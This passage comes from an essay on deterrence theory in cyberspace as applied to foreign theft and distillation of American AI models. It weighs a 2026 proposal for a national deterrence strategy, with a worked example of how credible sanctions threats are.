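The political scientist Joseph Nye, in *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2017), described four ways to discourage a cyberattack: punishment, denial, entanglement and norms. Punishment here includes criminal charges as well as sanctions and military retaliation, which states can threaten but courts can't.

Entanglement means that an attack would also hurt the attacker. China would suffer if it wrecked the American economy, because so much Chinese trade depends on that economy. Similarly, a laboratory that distils Claude needs Claude to keep giving good answers, so it has a reason not to sabotage the model, though no reason to stop copying it. A state whose companies rely on American AI services would also have a reason to leave them running, while a country as isolated as North Korea would have much less to lose.

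Norms work because an attacker's reputation suffers if other countries consider the act shameful. This requires a government that cares about its reputation and some agreement about what is shameful, which is missing for distillation. Russia responded to investigations of its athletes' doping and of the poisoning of the former spy Sergei Skripal by hacking the organisations involved, so the attempt to shame it led to more hacking, as Hinck and Maurer point out.

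Martin Libicki was more sceptical about punishment. In *Cyberdeterrence and Cyberwar* (2009), written for the research organisation RAND, he asked whether a state could be sure who had attacked it, and whether it could damage anything the attacker valued. Retaliation by hacking might also work only once, since the other side would fix the flaw that made it possible, and outsiders could join in and make the conflict more confusing. Either side might then escalate. Libicki thought it wiser to put defence first.

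Some of these doubts are now less serious. The American government has become fairly good at identifying who is behind major attacks, though proving it in public is harder. Sanctions also don't lose their effectiveness with use, as a hacking tool does. But punishment still risks escalation, and it is still hard to find something the attacker would hate to lose.

The most encouraging case is the agreement that Barack Obama and Xi Jinping reached in September 2015. Each country promised not to hack to steal trade secrets for its companies. The United States had charged five Chinese army officers in 2014 and was publicly considering sanctions. Canada had arrested Su Bin, a Chinese businessman who helped military hackers steal aircraft designs, and Chinese officials reportedly took his arrest more seriously than the charges. Security companies reported a significant drop in Chinese thefts from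 American firms after the agreement.

By late 2017 researchers were seeing more of these thefts again, and some believed the work had moved from the army to China's civilian intelligence service. The improvement lasted about two years, which is still more than the public accusations of distillation achieved in 2026. The improvement came from both threats and negotiation, and China could meet the American demand without giving up espionage altogether. A similar agreement on distillation would require more of China, because its government regards distillation as a normal way to develop AI.

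### The proposal for a national strategy

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the United States adopt a national strategy to deter other countries from stealing or sabotaging its AI. The strategy would cover theft of model weights, attacks on AI infrastructure and pressure on AI companies' staff. The case for it is strongest for weights, because a provider can't take them back once a foreign government has copied them, whereas it can cut off someone who is distilling its model partway through.

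The proposal combines a detailed, mostly secret policy for how American officials should respond to different attacks with a short public statement warning other governments to expect consequences such as sanctions. No office in the American government currently has the job of writing either. The summary of *AI Security Priorities* lists the strategy first among the ten most important priorities, although the section on the strategy labels it tenth. The strategy isn't among the ten priorities that the experts considered most cost-effective.

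The hard part is making the threat credible. Suppose a stolen model is worth $1 billion to a foreign government, and the United States threatens sanctions that would cost that government $5 billion but also cost American businesses $2 billion. Sanctions can't recover the model after the theft, so the United States would gain only a more believable threat next time. If that credibility is worth $500 million, the United States will probably back down, and a foreign government that understands this will steal the model.

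| Threat | Cost to the thief | Cost to the United States | Benefit of keeping its word | Would it carry out the threat? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy sanctions | $5 billion | $2 billion | $500 million | No |
| Moderate sanctions | $1.5 billion | $300 million | $500 million | Yes |

The moderate threat works better, even though its penalty is less than a third as heavy, as long as the thief thinks the chance of being identified and punished is more than two-thirds. This supports the proposal's suggestion of graduated responses, which match the penalty to the attack.

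A precise public list of penalties would make it embarrassing for the United States to back down, but it could also force the country into a response that doesn't fit the case. Attackers would also learn from it how much they could get away with. A vague statement avoids both problems, but attackers have more reason to doubt it. Gekker and colleagues favour a compromise, with clear public limits and a secret choice of responses. That seems sensible, but other governments also judge a threat by past behaviour, and in 2026 they saw the White House hold back from blacklisting DeepSeek because of a summit.

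Announcing which assets matter most could also show foreign governments what is worth stealing. The secrets belong to private companies, which may not want to report a theft to officials or lose foreign business in the retaliation. The government would need to decide in advance what companies must report and what help they would get in return.

The strategy would also have to specify when a company's attack counts as its government's. American agencies believe the Chinese government was probably aware of the distillation campaigns, but they haven't shown that it ordered them. If the strategy covered only attacks that a government had ordered, governments could avoid punishment by letting companies carry out the attacks. If it also covered attacks that a government had tolerated, governments would have more reason to stop them, but American officials would need to prove what a foreign government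 knew and could have prevented.
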